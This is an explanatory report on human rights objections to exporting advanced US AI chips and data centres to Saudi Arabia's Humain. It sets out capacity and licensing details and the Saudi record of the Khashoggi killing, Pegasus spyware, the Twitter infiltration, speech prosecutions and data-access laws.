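# Human rights objections to placing advanced US AI chips and models in Saudi Arabia

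## US-made computing power in Saudi Arabia and who controls it

Since 2025 the United States has allowed a Saudi state company to buy some of the most powerful American AI chips, and American firms have agreed to build, rent or run data centres in the kingdom. Human rights groups, journalists and some members of Congress object. The Saudi government has spied on, jailed and killed its critics, and the objectors fear that more computing power, along with the personal data passing through it, will make that government more powerful. Supporters of the deals reply that engagement gives the United States influence with the Saudi government, that China would supply the kingdom if America refused, and that a data centre under American management is harder to misuse. The dispute depends largely on practical details, such as how many chips have arrived and who controls access to them.

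### Chips, data centres and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. Developers use them to train models and to run them. In training, the chips process huge quantities of text, images or sound and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training a large model can occupy thousands of linked chips for months. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or transcribe a phone call. One answer takes very little processing power, but serving millions of users takes a lot. Many chips can do both jobs, and nothing in the hardware limits the subject matter, so a machine used to check company registrations can also be used to sort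 private messages.

A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network links. The industry often measures its size in megawatts (MW) of power, which makes it hard to compare a promised number of megawatts with a licensed number of chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives both units for one Saudi project, with 14 MW for about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and 70 MW for about 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin generation. These figures give a rough conversion of 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip.

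An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled item, such as an advanced chip, to a named buyer, often with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. A licence limits how many chips the buyer can receive, but the buyer may order fewer, receive them late or leave them uninstalled.

### Humain

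One company, Humain, is the Saudi party to nearly all of these deals. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's day-to-day ruler, launched it in May 2025, just before a meeting with President Donald Trump, and became its chairman. Its first owner was the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, which the crown prince also chairs. In November 2026 the oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of 49%, and PIF kept 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is also handing over computing and other digital assets. The sale changes little about who controls Humain, because the Saudi state owns most of Aramco as well.

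Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, reports that Humain trains its own models, including the Arabic language model ALLaM, which its makers designed partly to avoid culturally and politically sensitive topics. But Kahn expects the company to matter most for building data centres and leasing them to cloud and AI firms. Humain says it aims to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034.

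No American investor holds a controlling share of Humain today, but the company's ownership could still shift. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to list it in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. One analyst, Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates, sees the search for outside money as preparation for a closer arrangement with Washington on chips (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*).

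### Announced, licensed, delivered, running

The most widely cited figures are plans. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that Humain would build up to 500 MW of capacity over five years with several hundred thousand GPUs, starting with 18,000. Nvidia's rival AMD announced a joint investment with Humain of up to $10 billion for another 500 MW, spread over sites from Saudi Arabia to the United States. Under a revised plan in November 2025, Humain would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, a figure headlines have repeated since. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that the revised plan added sites in the United States to what had been a Saudi project, so some unknown part of the 600,000 will never enter the kingdom.

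Humain's overall target for 2030 has also changed. Hancock put it at 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 MW) in September 2026, but two months later PIF and Aramco were speaking of 3 gigawatts. For comparison, all data centres in Saudi Arabia totalled 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026.

The US government has licensed much less. Fortune (2025) reported in May 2025 that Trump had eased the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to Humain and to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. Specific approval came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. 35,000 chips is about 6% of 600,000, and enough for a site of about 80 MW if a GB300 draws roughly as much power as a B300.

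The word "equivalent" suggests that chips from other makers or later generations count toward the cap at some conversion rate, but the department's short statement doesn't give one. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would fit under the cap.

No larger approval for Saudi Arabia seems to have followed by early December 2026, although a company can hold a licence that nobody has publicised. Humain has not escaped the need for one, either. The United States recently moved the Emirates into a favoured export category that lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, and Hancock notes that Saudi Arabia does not yet have that status. (A separate rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, as Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)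 reported.)

On 29 December 2025, Amin announced that a first shipment of Nvidia chips had arrived and that his staff would have everything working before the new year, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The article does not give the number of chips.

Humain formally launched its Nvidia-based cloud service about eight months later, at the LEAP technology fair in Riyadh. Middle East AI News reports that the service runs on B300 systems, that customers already use more than 90% of the cluster, and that the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, one of the first customers, uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. The utilisation figure comes from Humain and is little guide to the cluster's size, since a small cluster fills up quickly.

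Two other sets of American chips are in use. A cluster of AMD processors with Cisco networking is serving customers, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*. Humain has also installed racks from the chip designer Qualcomm, beginning with 1,024 processors, and the target for 2026 is 200 MW, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Even if each processor drew as much power as Nvidia's newest chips, the first batch would need less than 4 MW.

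Humain has published no clear figure for its total working capacity, but the available evidence suggests it is small. The company plans for its Nvidia cloud to reach roughly 35 MW by the middle of 2027, so it must be below that now. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that a state infrastructure fund agreed in November 2026 to lend Humain money for about 25 MW of chips, and a larger sum for grid connections that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt. In 2025, Amin was promising two centres, in Riyadh and Dammam, of up to 100 MW each by the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. The present figures do not strictly contradict that promise, because a finished building can stand half empty. Still, working capacity looks like a few per cent of what the announcements describe, so objections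 to the 600,000 chips are for now about a planned deployment.

That is only partly reassuring, because analyzing stored messages with a model takes far fewer chips than training the model. Even a small cluster can seriously affect the people whose messages it processes.

### Owners, operators and tenants

This section distinguishes between the owner of the chips, the operator and the tenant. The operator runs the data centre, including its staff, locks, software and administrator passwords. The tenant rents computing time and decides how to use it. One company can fill all three roles, and the arrangement varies between projects in Saudi Arabia. The table sorts the main projects by these roles, with "unclear" where the companies' published descriptions do not give a definite answer.

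| Project | Owner of the chips | Operator | Tenant | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's own cloud | Humain | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies, Adobe | Running, on a small scale |
| xAI site, about 500 MW | Unclear | xAI and Humain together | xAI | Framework agreement, November 2025 |
| Together AI site, 250 MW | Apparently Humain | Apparently Humain, with Together AI's cloud software | Together AI's customers | Agreement, August 2026 |
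| Nebius at Oxagon, up to 50 MW | Unclear | Apparently Humain and DataVolt | Nebius and its customers | Preliminary agreement; site under construction |
| Amazon's part of the Riyadh "AI Zone", up to 50 MW | Unclear | Amazon Web Services | Amazon's cloud customers | Due by 2028 |
| Amazon's Saudi cloud region | Amazon Web Services | Amazon Web Services | Saudi public bodies and companies | Due in December 2026 |

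Humain's own cloud is the simplest case and the furthest along so far. Its tenants include the American software company Adobe, which is moving some of its regional work, data captioning, onto Humain's Qualcomm machines, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. In October 2026 Humain invited bids for a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh with an option to double it, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported. That same month, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of a further expansion would go to an unnamed American customer, which makes the project difficult for outsiders to assess.

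The largest single project is with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026 (Electrek, 2026). xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) announced that xAI and Humain would together "design, build, and operate" data centres in the kingdom. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, described Humain's part as hosting xAI, which sounds more like a landlord's role than a joint operator's. Musk put the first phase at 50 MW of the planned 500 MW, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). At the power ratios above, the full site would need roughly 150,000 to 215,000 chips. That is several times what the November 2025 approval lets Humain buy, so the project cannot reach its advertised size without further permission from Washington, regardless of who owns the hardware.

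Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power and hosts open models, has agreed with Humain on a new 250 MW centre. Fierce Network describes the deal as pairing Humain's machines with Together AI's platform and customers. As the leaseholder, Together AI is a middleman, and its clients around the world choose the workloads.

Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, is in a similar position at Oxagon, the industrial city of the Neom development on the Red Sea. It has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, with operations due to start in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) dates the first 100 MW to 2028. Humain's partner there, the developer DataVolt, leases the land from Oxagon under an earlier agreement,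 so a Saudi state project is also the landlord.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, has two separate projects in Saudi Arabia. One is a cloud region, a group of data centres that Amazon runs as part of its global service. In Al-Eqtisadiah's *أمازون ويب" تستثمر 10.3 مليار دولار في السعودية*, the company's Middle East chief puts the investment at $5.3 billion and describes three independent zones, which will let government bodies and companies store and process data inside the country. Amazon confirmed at the end of August 2026 that the region was on track for December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). As of 5 December, Amazon does not appear to have announced the opening.

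Amazon's other project is its share of the AI Zone that Humain is developing in Riyadh. In November 2025, the plan was for Amazon to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips there. By August 2026, the commitment was up to 50 MW by 2028, which would power perhaps 15,000 to 22,000 chips. Amazon may intend to add the rest later.

### Why the three roles raise different questions

Ownership matters most over the long run. A government that owns chips through its own company keeps them after a contract ends or relations with Washington worsen, and the United States can refuse future shipments far more easily than it can recover chips already delivered. The owner also collects the rent, and when the owner is Humain, that money goes to PIF and Aramco. Critics who regard the deals as a reward for the Saudi leadership object to these payments, and their objection applies even if every tenant is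 a harmless foreign business.

The operator's staff have administrator access, so they may be able to see who is using the machines, and sometimes what for, and they can cut a customer off. A Saudi prosecutor seeking data would also serve the demand on them. An American operator might resist such a demand where a Saudi state company would not, though it would have to consider its employees and property in the kingdom.

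The concerns about a tenant depend on what work it does and whose data it uses. Adobe's captioning on Humain's machines raises the worry that the Saudi authorities could gain access to data from outside the country. If a Saudi security agency rented space in Amazon's region, the worry would be that an American company was supplying the means of repression within Saudi Arabia. When the Ministry of Commerce runs inspections on Humain's cloud, the Saudi state is owner, operator and tenant, and outside parties only supply chips under licence.

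The xAI agreement is hard to place in any of these categories because, besides the data centre, it provides for xAI to deploy its Grok models across the country as a "unified national AI layer" for "every public and private entity". Under that plan, a Saudi ministry could use xAI's most capable models without owning chips, running a data centre or renting machines.

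## The Saudi record on surveillance, imprisonment and the killing of Jamal Khashoggi

Objectors to these deals mostly cite the Saudi government's past conduct, and they tend to choose the same cases. In 2021, 32 organisations, including Amnesty International and the Saudi rights group ALQST, urged Google to drop its plan for a cloud region in the kingdom. Their joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia*, cites the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, spyware attacks on activists, the recruitment of Twitter employees and a 20-year prison sentence for anonymous tweets. Longer sentences and an execution have followed.

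No use of AI appears in the court records or official inquiries into these cases. Saudi agents used spyware to get into phones and obtained Twitter's records through employees who already had access. In the speech prosecutions, nobody outside the government knows exactly how officials found each post, so automated searching may have played some part. The cases are better evidence of what the Saudi government will do to its critics than of what more chips would enable it to do.

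The strength of the evidence varies from case to case. An English judge has ruled on one of the spyware attacks, and an American jury has reached a verdict on part of the Twitter operation. The case against the crown prince over Khashoggi's death rests largely on an intelligence assessment whose sources outsiders cannot check. In several other cases, the Saudi government's motive is only alleged.

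### The killing in Istanbul

Khashoggi had once advised the head of Saudi foreign intelligence. He left for the United States in September 2017 and wrote columns for the Washington Post that criticised the crown prince. To marry Hatice Cengiz in Turkey, he needed a Saudi document showing that he was single, and on 28 September 2018 he went unannounced to the Saudi consulate in Istanbul to get it. The staff treated him well and told him to come back for it on 2 October.

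The fullest public account of Khashoggi's killing is the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019), by Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. It is an expert's investigation, not a court judgment. Callamard relied heavily on audio from inside the Saudi consulate that Turkish intelligence held. Turkish officials let her hear parts of it but forbade her to take notes on the last and most important conversations, so she reconstructed those from memory.

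Planning began within hours of Khashoggi's first visit to the consulate. A security attaché there discussed Khashoggi's return by phone with Maher Mutreb, an intelligence officer who worked with the crown prince's adviser Saud al-Qahtani. That evening the consul general talked about an urgent, top secret assignment. Fifteen Saudi officials then travelled to Istanbul, nine of them on a private jet that landed at 03:30 on 2 October with diplomatic clearance. The team included Salah Tubaigy, a forensic doctor from the interior ministry. Witnesses told Turkish prosecutors that the consul general had ordered non-Saudi staff to stay away that day or go home at noon.

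At 13:02, Mutreb asked Tubaigy whether it was possible to put "the trunk" in a bag. Tubaigy said it was too heavy, and talked about separating joints and wrapping the pieces in plastic. Khashoggi left his phones with Cengiz outside and entered at 13:15. The men told him that Interpol wanted him back in Saudi Arabia and that they had come to take him. They ordered him to send his son a message, and he refused. The recording then has sounds of a struggle. Intelligence officers from Turkey and other countries thought the men might have injected him with a sedative and then suffocated him with a plastic bag.

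Nobody has found Khashoggi's remains, and some details of his death are still unsettled. Turkish intelligence estimated that he might have died within ten minutes of entering the consulate. That is hard to reconcile with Callamard's timeline, in which he is still speaking at 13:33. Turkish analysts identified a sound at 13:39 as a saw, but Callamard and her colleagues could not determine the source of the noises. Security cameras later filmed men carrying bags into the consul general's residence, and a member of the team leaving the consulate in what appeared to be Khashoggi's clothes.

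The conversation about joints and plastic is strong evidence that the team had prepared for a death before Khashoggi arrived. Given the talk of taking him home, the plan may have been to kidnap him, with killing as the alternative. Callamard considered the original plan a secondary question under international law. Saudi officials had killed him in a Saudi consulate, so she held the state responsible for an extrajudicial killing, whoever gave the order.

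The killing has also been linked to PIF, the fund that now controls Humain. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* says PIF facilitated and benefited from abuses linked to the crown prince, including Khashoggi's murder. The private jets the team used belonged to Sky Prime Aviation, a Riyadh charter company. Corporate papers that surfaced in a Canadian lawsuit in 2021 include an order transferring the company to PIF in late 2017, but they do not establish that the fund's managers knew the purpose of the flights.

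### Saudi denials and the trials

For more than two weeks the Saudi government denied killing or detaining Khashoggi. On 3 October it told the Associated Press that he had left the consulate shortly after his visit. The crown prince repeated this to Bloomberg two days later. On 8 October the crown prince's brother Khalid, then ambassador in Washington, called reports of a killing or detention "absolutely false, and baseless". Saudi officials kept Turkish investigators out of the consulate until 15 October, and then allowed them six hours inside. Callamard found credible evidence that someone had already cleaned the scene thoroughly, perhaps with forensic methods.

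On 20 October the Saudi government admitted that Khashoggi had died inside the consulate, and at first said he had died in a fight. It later said that a mission to bring him home had been botched and that a "local collaborator" had then disposed of the body, according to *Khashoggi Killing Inquiry Should Look Into Saudi Prince's Role, U.N. Expert Says*, a New York Times article reposted by the AARC Library. Saudi prosecutors said that the leader of the team in Istanbul had decided on the killing himself and that the crown prince had known nothing about it.

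Eleven people went on trial in Riyadh behind closed doors. Diplomats could attend some hearings if they kept the details secret. Callamard objected that observers bound to secrecy could not vouch for the proceedings, and she called for the trial's suspension. In December 2019 the court sentenced five defendants to death and three to prison, and acquitted the other three. Khashoggi's sons then announced that they forgave the killers, and in September 2020 a final ruling replaced the death sentences with 20 years in prison. The other three convicts received seven to ten years.

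The court convicted none of the senior figures. It acquitted Ahmed al-Asiri, a former deputy head of intelligence, for lack of evidence, and prosecutors never charged al-Qahtani. Callamard had found credible evidence warranting further investigation of high-level officials, including the crown prince, but she had not made a finding of guilt. Adel al-Jubeir, then a Saudi minister for foreign affairs, said her report contained contradictions and repeated old claims.

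Courts elsewhere have not ruled on the crown prince's role either. Cyprus Mail's *French judge opens inquiry into Khashoggi killing* (2026) reports that a Turkish court halted its trial of 26 Saudi suspects in 2022 and passed the case to Saudi Arabia. An American court dismissed a civil suit by Cengiz after the Biden administration recognised the crown prince's immunity as prime minister. According to the same article, the Paris Court of Appeal let two campaign groups, TRIAL International and Reporters Without Borders, proceed with complaints of torture and enforced disappearance in May 2026, and a French judge is now investigating. TRIAL International's *Mohammed bin Salman* describes the crown prince as a suspected accomplice. French prosecutions of this kind generally require the suspect to be in France, so a trial is unlikely any time soon.

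### What US intelligence concluded about the crown prince

In February 2021, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, released *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi*. The office assessed that the crown prince approved an operation to "capture or kill" Khashoggi. This wording also covers approving a kidnapping and accepting that it might end in death, though press reports often shorten it to a finding that he ordered the murder.

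ODNI inferred the crown prince's approval from three things. He had had absolute control of the security and intelligence services since 2017, so officials were very unlikely to attempt something like this without his permission. People close to him took part. He also supported violent measures to silence dissidents abroad. The involvement of people close to him seems the strongest evidence, because seven of the 15 men belonged to the Rapid Intervention Force, a bodyguard unit that exists to protect the crown prince and answers only to him. For the operation to have been rogue, his own guards would have had to fly to another country to seize a famous critic without telling him.

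The public text cites no recording, witness or intercepted order. ODNI had "high confidence" that 18 people, including al-Qahtani and al-Asiri, were complicit in or responsible for the death, but it stated no confidence level for its judgment about the crown prince. It did not know whether the 18 had expected Khashoggi to die, or how far in advance Saudi officials had decided to harm him. Other, classified intelligence may exist, but Callamard obtained no credible evidence that American agencies had intercepted the crown prince's communications.

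The Saudi foreign ministry rejected the assessment the day it appeared. Its statement, which the Saudi Press Agency published as *The Government of The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Completely Rejects the Assessment* (2021), called the conclusions about the leadership "negative, false and unacceptable". According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia categorically rejects US report on murder of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021), the ministry called the killing an abhorrent crime by a group of individuals. The crown prince denies ordering it but has accepted that it happened "under my watch".

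### How Pegasus works, and how researchers traced it

Pegasus is commercial spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It secretly takes over a phone and reads its contents. The best public description of it in a Saudi case comes from the High Court in London. In *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, Saini (2026) drew on a leaked NSO product booklet and expert evidence.

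An attack can begin with a text message containing a link. When the phone's owner taps it, the phone contacts an NSO-built server through a chain of proxies, intermediate machines that hide the server's location. The server sends back code that breaks into the core of the phone's operating system. Some versions need no tap. Once installed, Pegasus survives a restart and blocks software updates that might disrupt it. The customer can copy everything stored on the phone, track its location, record calls, and switch on the microphone or camera. Encrypted messaging offers little protection because the spyware reads messages on the phone itself. The customer can later remove the spyware remotely, aiming to leave no trace.

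Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, worked out how to find this hidden network. In 2016 its researcher Bill Marczak received suspicious messages from an activist in the United Arab Emirates and opened the links under controlled conditions. He recorded how the servers responded, then searched the internet for others that responded the same way. He found 237 addresses, some tied to domain names that NSO had registered. After NSO changed its infrastructure, he found 1,091 new proxy servers and sorted them into 36 groups, each apparently serving one government customer.

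He then looked for the customers' targets using a method called DNS cache probing. An internet provider keeps a temporary record of the web addresses its subscribers' devices have recently looked up. A researcher who finds Pegasus addresses in that record can tell that someone on the network probably has an infected device, but not who. For one group, the method pointed to two providers in Quebec, and the locations and times matched the movements of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Montreal.

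Marczak named this group's customer Operator KINGDOM. Its six publicly known targets, all with Saudi connections, were Abdulaziz, al-Masarir, the activist Yahya Assiri, an Amnesty researcher, another Saudi activist, and Ben Hubbard, an American journalist who was writing a book about the crown prince. KINGDOM was the only operator whose web addresses showed likely infections inside Saudi Arabia. Saini accepted evidence that Saudi representatives had met NSO in 2017 and bought Pegasus that summer.

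Forensic evidence shows that these phones received Pegasus links, but the attribution to Saudi Arabia is circumstantial. It is based on only six known targets and no signed order from a Saudi official, and it depends partly on NSO's statement that it sells only to governments. Still, another government would have needed a reason to pursue Saudi dissidents in Canada and Britain as well as people within the kingdom, and nobody has convincingly identified such a government. An English court has since accepted the attribution.

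### The people around Khashoggi

Khashoggi trusted Abdulaziz and planned human rights projects with him. His messages to Abdulaziz included harsh criticism of the crown prince. Citizen Lab published its findings on Abdulaziz's phone on 1 October 2018, the day before Khashoggi was killed. In a lawsuit filed in Israel that December, Abdulaziz alleged that NSO had helped the Saudi authorities read these messages.

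It's plausible that Saudi officials read Khashoggi's messages with Abdulaziz, since the spyware gave its operator access to them. There is no public proof that the messages led to the decision to kill Khashoggi, who was already well known for criticizing the Saudi government in print.

Researchers have also examined the phones of two women close to Khashoggi. Amnesty's laboratory reported in 2021 that Pegasus had infected Cengiz's phone four days after the killing, too late to have helped in planning it. Later that year the Washington Post reported Marczak's analysis of a phone belonging to Hanan Elatr, whom Khashoggi had married in the United States. It indicated that someone had tried to install Pegasus in April 2018, while Emirati officials were holding her and her devices in Dubai. Marczak could not confirm that the installation succeeded, and the evidence pointed to the Emirates, not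 Saudi Arabia.

NSO denies any role in the murder. In January 2019 its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, told the Israeli news site Ynet that a review of the company's clients had shown no NSO product had targeted Khashoggi. He would neither confirm nor deny selling to Saudi Arabia. Even if no NSO product targeted Khashoggi, an operator with access to Abdulaziz's phone could have read both sides of their conversations.

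### Ghanem al-Masarir's lawsuit

Ghanem al-Masarir is a Saudi satirist who has lived in Britain since 2003, and his YouTube videos mocking the royal family have drawn more than 345 million views. In June 2018 he tapped links in three text messages, one disguised as a DHL parcel notice. Abdulaziz received an almost identical notice the same day. Marczak examined al-Masarir's two iPhones and found that neither would install updates, although both had enough storage and a working connection. This is a typical effect of Pegasus. A device on the British network al-Masarir used had also been contacting KINGDOM's servers.

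On 31 August 2018 two men followed al-Masarir from a London café and beat him. One wore an earpiece, and they shouted at him for talking about the Saudi royal family, though he had not done so that day. He sued the Saudi state in 2019 over the hacking and the assault.

Saudi Arabia mainly claimed immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not ordinarily judge another state. Its lawyers also argued that al-Masarir had not proved Saudi responsibility. In August 2022 another High Court judge, Julian Knowles, rejected both arguments and found it more likely than not that Saudi Arabia was behind the hacking and the attack. The Court of Appeal later dismissed Saudi Arabia's appeal because the kingdom failed to deposit money for legal costs, and the kingdom has taken no part in the case since late 2023.

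In January 2026 Saini entered judgment without a trial, holding that Saudi Arabia had no real prospect of defending either allegation. The Record's *Judge awards British critic of Saudis $4.1 million* reports an award of more than £3 million. The judgment is somewhat weaker because Saudi Arabia was absent and nobody cross-examined Marczak on its behalf. Saudi lawyers did contest the facts in 2022, however, with two statements from their solicitor and no direct witness. Evidence in a spyware case is unlikely to be tested much more than that. Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026) called the ruling a victory for everyone affected by digital repression across borders. Payment is uncertain, because the kingdom had already ignored orders to pay £330,000 in costs, and Saini expected that al-Masarir would have to pursue the money in other countries.

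### The Twitter employees

The Twitter operation went through an employee and needed no hacking. According to the appeals court's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East. The following June he showed a group of Saudi entrepreneurs around the San Francisco office and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman. Binasaker started with routine requests, such as a verification badge for the prince's account.

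At a meeting in London in December 2014, Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that published allegations of corruption in the royal family, and Binasaker afterwards emailed Abouammo a dossier on it. Abouammo then began opening the account in Profile Viewer, an internal Twitter tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which help to locate a device. In February 2015 he looked up a second account. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and he sent the same amount twice more after Abouammo left Twitter.

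Twitter's logs and bank records prove the lookups and payments. Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between Abouammo and Binasaker, and the trial judge acknowledged there was no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed the data on, although the circumstantial evidence was substantial. Abouammo denied passing it on and said Binasaker had paid him for consulting. In 2022 a jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him on five others.

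The latest ruling removes only one of the six convictions. When FBI agents visited Abouammo's Seattle home in 2018, he created a fake invoice for his consulting and emailed it to them while they waited downstairs. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors should have brought the falsification charge in Seattle, where he made the document, rather than in San Francisco. This was the only charge before the justices, according to Courthouse News' *Feds lose Supreme Court duel over Twitter-era obstruction probe*. The foreign-agent, fraud and money-laundering convictions stand, and the case has returned to the appeal court, which had already ordered a new sentence in 2024. Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that Abouammo left prison in June 2025.

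A second Twitter employee, the Saudi citizen Ali Alzabarah, may have done more damage, but no court has tried him. Prosecutors accuse him of looking up thousands of accounts, Middle East Eye reported. He left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter's managers confronted him in 2015 and resigned by email on the way, according to the complaint summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He then took a job at the crown prince's personal foundation. Saudi Arabia was not a party to Abouammo's trial and did not give the jury its own account.

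Rights groups link the stolen Twitter data to Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker whom Saudi authorities arrested in 2018. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2021 for anonymous satirical tweets. At Abouammo's sentencing, the sister of an unnamed aid worker whose case closely resembled al-Sadhan's testified that interrogators had beaten her brother and given him electric shocks. The link to the stolen data is fairly likely, given how many accounts Alzabarah allegedly accessed. But the two accounts in Abouammo's case belonged to other people, and his conviction does not establish how Saudi authorities identified al-Sadhan.

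### Prison and execution for online posts

Saudi prosecutors bring most speech cases under a counterterrorism law before the Specialized Criminal Court. The government does not usually deny the prosecutions, so disputes are about whether the defendants' posts were crimes and whether the trials were fair. Closed hearings make both questions hard for outsiders to judge. Human Rights Watch describes the law's provisions as vague and overbroad and the trials as unfair.

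Salma al-Shehab was a doctoral student at the University of Leeds when Saudi authorities arrested her during a visit home in January 2021. She had posted on social media in support of women's rights. A court sentenced her to six years in prison, and an appeals court raised this to 34 years in August 2022. Later rulings cut the term to 27 years and then, in September 2024, to four years in prison with another four suspended. She left prison in February 2025. Nourah al-Qahtani received a 45-year sentence, also for social media activity.

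Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher whose accounts had only a handful of followers, received the most extreme sentence. In July 2023 the court sentenced him to death for posts on X and activity on YouTube. An appeal court overturned the death sentence in August 2024, and a month later the judges replaced it with 30 years in prison. His brother Asaad, also a teacher, was convicted in May 2024 over his own posts and was released in February 2025.

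In September 2023, Fox News asked the crown prince about the death sentence in this case. He confirmed it, said he was ashamed of it, and blamed bad laws that his government was trying to change. He also said he could not tell a judge to disregard the law. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the royal court took direct oversight of the prosecution service in 2017, as the 2021 joint statement noted.

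Humain and DataVolt are building data centres in Oxagon, which is part of Neom. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities forcibly evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe from the Neom area. Security forces killed one resident who protested. The Saudi authorities said that he had opened fire on officers who came to arrest him. Courts sentenced three other people to death and two to 50 years in prison for resisting the evictions.

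In June 2025 Saudi Arabia executed the journalist Turki al-Jasser, whom police had arrested at his home in 2018. The interior ministry said a court had convicted him of treason and terrorism offences. Press freedom groups consider the charges a pretext and say officials suspected him of running an anonymous Twitter account that accused royals of corruption. Some campaigners also suspect that Saudi Arabia's infiltration of Twitter exposed him, but there is no public proof of this. The government has released no trial record that would let anyone check its account.

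## The objection to storing and processing people's data under Saudi law

Rights groups objected to American data centres in Saudi Arabia years before anyone proposed shipping advanced AI chips there. Google announced a cloud region in the kingdom in December 2020, Microsoft in February 2023 and Amazon in March 2024, and each time the groups worried mainly about people's data. A Saudi official who wants customer files stored in Ireland has to ask the foreign company that holds them, which can usually refuse. If the company stores them in Riyadh, the files, the machines and some of the staff are in a country where the royal court oversees the prosecutors, and the company can't count on an independent judge to stop the prosecutors.

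In the known operations against dissidents, Saudi agents had to infect phones abroad or recruit Twitter employees in San Francisco. The groups fear that a data centre in Saudi Arabia would let the government get similar information with much less effort.

### Demands under Saudi law

The most common way for officials to get data is to send the company a written demand. Four sets of Saudi rules affect what they can ask for.

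The 2007 anti-cybercrime law makes it a crime to produce, send or store "material impinging on public order, religious values, public morals, or privacy". The provision contains little about how investigators obtain data, but such a vague offence makes almost any demand for data easy to justify. If prosecutors treat a satirical post as harming public order, the records identifying its author are evidence in a criminal case. Human Rights Watch warned in 2023 that the authorities could use the law this way to make Microsoft hand over user data.

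Saudi Arabia's 2017 counterterrorism law lets prosecutors and the state security agency monitor communications, search property and seize assets without a judge's approval, as Human Rights Watch pointed out when the government issued it. Prosecutors also use the law against online critics, so its powers extend well beyond people suspected of violence.

Saudi Arabia also has a newer data protection law, which restricts what companies may do with personal information. But it allows state agencies to access data for "security reasons", a term that Human Rights Watch considers overly broad and ill-defined. The law therefore probably protects people's data from companies much better than from state agencies such as the interior ministry.

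The Cloud Computing Regulatory Framework requires providers to remove content that the authorities call unlawful, or block it within the country. They must also notify the government "without undue delay" if they discover content that may break Saudi law. This duty to report seems more worrying for privacy, since it applies even when no official has asked for anything. Many AI services automatically scan what users type to catch misuse, so their providers could end up with a lot to report, while a provider that never looks inside its customers' files will discover very little.

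There seems to be no public case of Saudi officials using these rules to obtain data from an American company's data centre in the kingdom. This offers little reassurance, because the data centres are new and the authorities would have good reason to keep such a demand secret.

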